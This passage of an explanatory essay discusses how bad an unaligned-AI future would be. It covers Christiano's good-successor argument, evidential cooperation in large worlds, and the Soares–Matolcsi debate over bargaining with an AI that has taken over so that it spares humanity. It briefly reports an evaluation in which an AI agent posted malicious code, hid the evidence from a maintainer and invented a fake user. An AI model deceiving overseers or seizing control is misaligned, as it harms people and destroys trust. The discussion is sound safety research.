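If the civilizations went extinct instead of handing over, *V* would be only 0.5. If half the handovers went to worthless recipients, *V* = 0.5 + 0.2*V*, which gives 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. Careful screening raises this by about 0.2 in this example, to about 0.83. That is still below 0.9, so a civilization that valued a good outcome elsewhere as much as its own would prefer Christiano's gamble to joining this network. It would gain by handing over only if its own chance of a good outcome were below 83%.

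The commenter's tentative strategy was to find a group of civilizations that mostly hand over to one another when they fail at alignment, and that others can recognize without simulating them in detail. Enough of the group must also have some chance of solving alignment themselves. If each had a 5% chance of a good outcome and an 85% chance of handing over, the total chance of a good outcome would be 0.05 / 0.15, or about 33%, because most of the worlds would pass from one generous civilization to another until one went extinct. The commenter doubted that this strategy was the best.

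### Which AIs the argument covers

Christiano wanted to answer people in the alignment community who believe that no unaligned AI would be a good successor. If his argument works, an evolved civilization that has passed a reliable test is at least one exception. He thinks that if there are any good successors, there are probably lots, and that finding the boundary between good and bad successors is an important problem.

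Christiano calls the exchange a "hideously intractable" way to make an AI, and doesn't offer it as a practical plan. It also gives people no reason to trust an AI trained by present methods, because such an AI didn't evolve in a world like ours, and nobody has a reliable way to find out whether it would give up its own world to strangers. A company that handed over control because its AI seemed friendly would be acting like a civilization that gives its world to anyone, and the test is supposed to screen out such civilizations.

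## How far cooperation changes the badness of an unaligned AI future

Christiano's exchange of worlds requires simulations that nobody can run yet. In a later essay he looked for reasons to be generous to strangers that don't depend on simulating them. He imagines a person from Earth and a person from an alien civilization who meet through a wormhole, play one prisoner's dilemma, and never meet again. A player who cooperates takes on a 1% chance of dying. A player who defects gives the other player a 2% chance of dying. Each player's own risk of death is then:

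| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1% | about 3% |
| Defect | 0% | 2% |

Defecting is one percentage point safer whatever the other player does.

### Kindness, correlation and reciprocity

A player might cooperate out of kindness. Let *K* be how much the player values the other's survival compared with their own. Cooperating exposes the player to a 1% risk and spares the other a 2% risk, so kindness alone is enough reason to cooperate if *K* is above 0.5.

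The players may also think alike. Let *C* be how much more likely the other is to cooperate if this player does, simply because their decisions are similar. Finally, the other player may try to predict this player's choice and respond in kind. Let *R* be the extra chance of cooperation that comes from such predictions. Christiano calls this reciprocity. He adds the three together, and concludes that a player should cooperate if

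*K* + *C* + *R* > 0.5

With *K* = 0.2 and *C* = 0.1, for example, *R* would have to be above 0.2. Christiano doubts that reciprocity alone could do this much, because civilizations like ours are bad at predicting strangers.

The rule is slightly too generous. If the other player is more likely to cooperate, they are also more likely to bear the 1% risk, and a kind player would mind that. If we include this risk to the other player and leave out *R*, the condition is 2(*K* + *C*) > 1 + *CK*. When *K* and *C* are equal, each must exceed about 0.27 instead of 0.25.

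This small correction becomes important in a very large universe, where games like this would happen again and again. *C* and *K* may be tiny for any one stranger, but their totals over all strangers could be enormous. Christiano therefore works with averages over all the players, which he writes as E. If one player cooperates, they should expect the share of players who cooperate to be higher by E[*C*]. The benefits go to those players' partners, whom the player values at E[*K*] on average, so they are worth 2% × E[*C*]E[*K*]. The costs fall on the players who cooperate, and come to 1% × E[*CK*]. Cooperating is worthwhile if

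E[*CK*] < 2E[*C*]E[*K*]

If *C* and *K* are unrelated, E[*CK*] equals E[*C*]E[*K*] and the condition holds, however small *C* and *K* are. Suppose that *C* is 0.1 for one player in ten and 0 for the rest, and that *K* has the same distribution. If the players with nonzero *C* and those with nonzero *K* overlap only by chance, E[*CK*] is 0.0001, which is below the limit of 0.0002. If they are the same people, E[*CK*] is 0.001, five times the limit. With cooperation, the people this player cares about would then take risks for people the player doesn't care about.

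Christiano thinks this gives impartial people a strong reason to cooperate, even with those whose values are very different. The reason is much weaker for selfish people, who mostly care about themselves and others almost identical to them. He also thinks there is a good chance that this whole view is wrong.

### Cooperation as a bargain

The researcher Caspar Oesterheld had introduced the general idea in 2017 as "multiverse-wide superrationality". Most people now call it *evidential cooperation in large worlds*, or ECL. It is the argument that in a very large universe people should help other value systems, because doing so is evidence that many distant agents do the same. It applies only to agents who care about what happens far away. A paperclip maximizer that wanted paperclips in other galaxies could take part, but an AI that cared only about its own reward would have no reason to.

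Agents who never communicate still have to settle on the same compromise. Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) treats this as a bargaining problem in which nobody knows for certain what the others want. He suggests that agents might converge on the Nash bargaining solution, a standard compromise in game theory that maximizes the product of the parties' gains. But he also finds cases where some agents could do better by leaving the bargain and making a separate one among themselves.

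In Treutlein's model, how much an agent gains from compromise also depends heavily on what it believes about other agents. In a large universe, an agent's own actions have little effect on how well it does compared with everyone else's. If it thinks that three quarters of the others share its values and one quarter share a different set, a compromise helps it only if each agent in the minority gives the majority at least three times as much as each agent in the majority gives up.

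The gains from cooperation can shrink quickly as each side expects fewer agents to share the other side's values. Suppose there are two value systems and the benefit of resources grows with their square root, so that a first galaxy is worth more than a second. If each side thinks that half of all agents have the other side's values, the best equal bargain makes both 41% better off. If each thinks the other's share is a quarter, the gain is 5%, and at a tenth it is 0.6%. The gains fall more slowly if benefits level off faster, as with logarithmic returns. Treutlein argues that doubting whether the others reason similarly enough to cooperate has the same effect as believing that there are fewer of them.

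### Should people count an unaligned AI's aims in its favour?

If ECL is right, people might have a reason to be glad when an unaligned AI achieves its aims, even if they see no value in those aims. Accommodating them would give people evidence that distant AIs accommodate human aims.

Lukas Finnveden doubts that this reason is strong. It requires human choices to be evidence about what distant unaligned AIs choose. He thinks they are probably better evidence about evolved aliens, because an AI's mind is likely to be less like a human's and it will face different decisions. He thinks ECL is unlikely to reduce the value of preventing misalignment by more than half. In a draft of *Implications of ECL*, he also points out that similar reasoning applies to extinction from other causes, because aliens might use the space that humans left empty. For people who care most about the long-run future,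 work on extinction is the main alternative to work on AI takeover, so the two effects partly cancel out when these people choose which to work on.

Finnveden roughly estimates that people should care at least 10% as much about the values of humans who disagree with them as about their own. He would be surprised if the figure for a random alien civilization were above 50%. He gives no figure for distant AIs, but Treutlein's model suggests that the figure could be very small if people doubt that such AIs reason like them.

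ECL may have more effect on which kind of unaligned AI people would want if alignment failed. Finnveden estimates that ECL could make it 1.5 to 10 times as valuable to work on getting such AIs to treat alien civilizations well. But he finds it hard to tell which changes to an AI's other aims distant AIs would prefer.

### Would the AI spare anyone?

Christiano's 2018 argument is about what people should do while they still have a choice. It isn't meant to show how an AI that has already taken over would act. Some people hope that such an AI would spare humanity anyway, because a sophisticated decision theory would lead it to cooperate.

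Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute rejects this hope. An AI with a good decision theory cooperates when doing so gets it more of what it wants. It would defect against a rock with "cooperate" painted on it, because the rock does the same thing whatever the AI does. People who release an AI without knowing whether it will cooperate in return are like the rock. To make a bargain, they would have to understand the AI well enough to release it only if it would keep its side. Soares thinks anyone who could do this could probably build an aligned AI instead.

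An AI would also have strong reasons to look trustworthy, and AI systems already deceive people. In his Hinton Lectures, Christiano described a safety evaluation in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that the agent hid the evidence from the software's maintainer and invented a second user to argue that its request was reasonable.

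David Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes that the reward for sparing people come from humans who solve alignment in some other branch of history. Suppose these humans settle much of the universe. They could simulate many societies on the verge of building advanced AI and let an unaligned AI take over in each simulation. If the AI leaves people free on Earth and modifies itself so that it will never harm them, the simulators give it ten real planets. It has to do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. If it harms people or stops to investigate, it gets at most a computer to run on.

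Let *s* be the AI's probability of being in such a simulation. Sparing Earth gains it ten planets if it is, and costs it one planet if it isn't. If the AI values every planet equally, it should spare Earth when

10*s* > 1 − *s*

so *s* has to be above 1 in 11, or about 9%.

Keeping Earth habitable could lose the AI much more than a planet, because it might slow the AI's expansion. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose it at most one part in 100 million of the resources it could reach. He thinks the winners could offer one part in 10 million, which is again ten times the loss and leaves the threshold at 1 in 11.

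Soares objected that the number of simulations shouldn't matter to an AI that cares about its total number of paperclips across all branches. If humans succeed in a fraction *a* of branches, sparing Earth in the rest gains the AI paperclips only if those humans hand over more than (1 − *a*)/*a* planets for each branch in which they succeed. That is 9 planets if *a* is 10%, and about a million if *a* is one in a million, which is still a tiny share of the universe. If *a* is 1 in 2⁷⁵, it is about 4 × 10²² planets. Soares thought that once a civilization was heading for failure, branches in which the same people survived might be even rarer than 1 in 2⁷⁵.

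Matolcsi replied that small accidents matter more than that. A war could stop chip production, or an important researcher could fall ill. He added that if the outcome were so nearly fixed, Soares would have little reason to work on AI safety. Soares answered that nobody knows which way it is fixed, and that he works for the worlds where his choices matter. He agreed that survivors would be much less rare among branches that split off fifty years ago, but they would be less closely related to us, with many more failed worlds to rescue and less reason to choose ours. Other AIs and aliens might also make competing offers to the AI.

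It is also unclear whether the winners would keep their promise. Matolcsi says he would, and he wrote his post partly so that a future AI could read it and take the offer seriously. A commenter compared his promise to a child's vow to spend all their money on comic books when they grow up. Matolcsi thought a rich adult might well keep such a promise if it cost only one part in 100 million of their money. Total utilitarians would have a principled reason to refuse, since they would be giving up ten planets to save one.

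Soares later conceded part of the argument. He had thought that simulators would struggle to guess which AIs really existed, so their offers would be spread too thinly. Matolcsi persuaded him that they could avoid this problem, and that an AI that couldn't tell a simulation from reality should accept the trade. Soares still thinks the scheme amounts to aliens buying humans from the AI that conquered them, and that the aliens would more likely do something weird with the humans than something nice. The exchange makes it hard to be certain that an unaligned AI would kill everyone, but it gives little reason to expect that the AI would spare us.

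Simulations might influence an AI even if nobody runs them as tests. In *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*, Tom Davidson argues that any simulation of our period would contain information that acausal traders want, such as who ends up in power and what they value. People who ran simulations for entertainment could sell it to them. If so, more kinds of simulation might bring a reward for good behaviour. One commenter replied that nobody can be sure acausal trade happens, since every known decision theory has serious problems. The commenter also pointed out that civilizations can simulate only a sample of the others, so some might try to benefit from trade without giving anything in return. Davidson thought the simulators could prevent this by rewarding only the civilizations they saw being generous.

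An AI that had no interest in sparing humans might still do some good through ECL. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) considers agents who mostly want things that nobody else values, such as simulations of themselves, but who also care a little about something widely valued, such as flourishing civilizations. Suppose an agent's choice is equally good evidence about a million others who share the wider value and only 1,000 who share the private one. Spending on the wider value then has 1,000 times the effect, so the agent should choose it even if it cares 500 times as much about its private goal. This holds for a dictator who controls everything on Earth, so it should also hold for an AI that has taken over. But the AI would have to accept ECL and care at least slightly about something good that other agents also value, because cooperating on a worthless shared goal would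 only produce more of something worthless.

### What reducing the risk is worth

Let an aligned future be worth 100 and an unaligned one be worth *u*. If the risk of an AI takeover is *r* and nothing else can go wrong, the future is worth 100(1 − *r*) + *ru* on average. Lowering the risk by one percentage point adds (100 − *u*)/100.

| Value of an unaligned future (*u*) | Gain from removing one percentage point of risk | Loss from a 10% risk |
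|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 25 (Christiano's 2018 guess) | 0.75 | 7.5 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 90 (the bar for a good successor) | 0.1 | 1 |

Finnveden thinks ECL is unlikely to halve the value of preventing misalignment. For someone who starts at *u* = 0, this means ECL is unlikely to raise *u* above 50. Christiano's guess lowers the value of preventing takeover by a quarter. Someone who shared this guess could still put alignment first, unless another problem was nearly as important to begin with.

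In November 2026 Christiano told Patel that the chance of an AI takeover within a year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions. Wells reports that in the Hinton Lectures Christiano called takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible. At *u* = 25, a 50% risk removes 37.5 of the 100 points. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms for now, because their security is too weak to prevent theft. If a lab slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal its methods and race ahead.

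The table is based on the assumption that people would use the universe well if they stayed in control. William MacAskill argued in the 2025 essay series *Better Futures* that even if humanity survives, its future may fall far short of the best it could achieve. Suppose the best achievable future has a value of 100 and people would reach only 40. If an unaligned AI would still reach 25, removing a percentage point of risk is worth 0.15 instead of 0.75. But whatever makes the best future hard for humans to reach could make it hard for an AI too. If the AI achieves a quarter of what humans would, it reaches only 10, and removing a point of risk is worth 0.3. If MacAskill is right, people have reason to improve the futures in which they stay in control as well as to make those futures more likely.

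Aliens matter when the alternative to AI takeover is extinction. In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden cites an old estimate of his that aliens would not reach about a third of the space humans could otherwise claim. If humans died out, aliens might therefore use the other two thirds. If people value what aliens do half as much as what humans would do, extinction is worth about 33. Replacing a percentage point of takeover risk with a point of extinction risk then gains 0.33 if *u* is 0, gains 0.08 if *u* is 25, and loses 0.57 if *u* is 90. These figures assume that an AI that took over would expand and keep the aliens out.

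These figures exclude the people alive when an AI takes over, whom Christiano's 2018 essay sets aside. In a comment that Matolcsi quotes, Christiano put the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at around 50%. If "billions" means two billion, removing one percentage point of takeover risk saves about 10 million lives on average, whatever *u* is. A bargain like Matolcsi's could reduce the number of deaths, but an AI rushing to seize power might still kill many people in the process. Sparing Earth would barely raise *u*, because Soares estimates that a whole star system is only about one part in 10²⁴ of the resources within reach.
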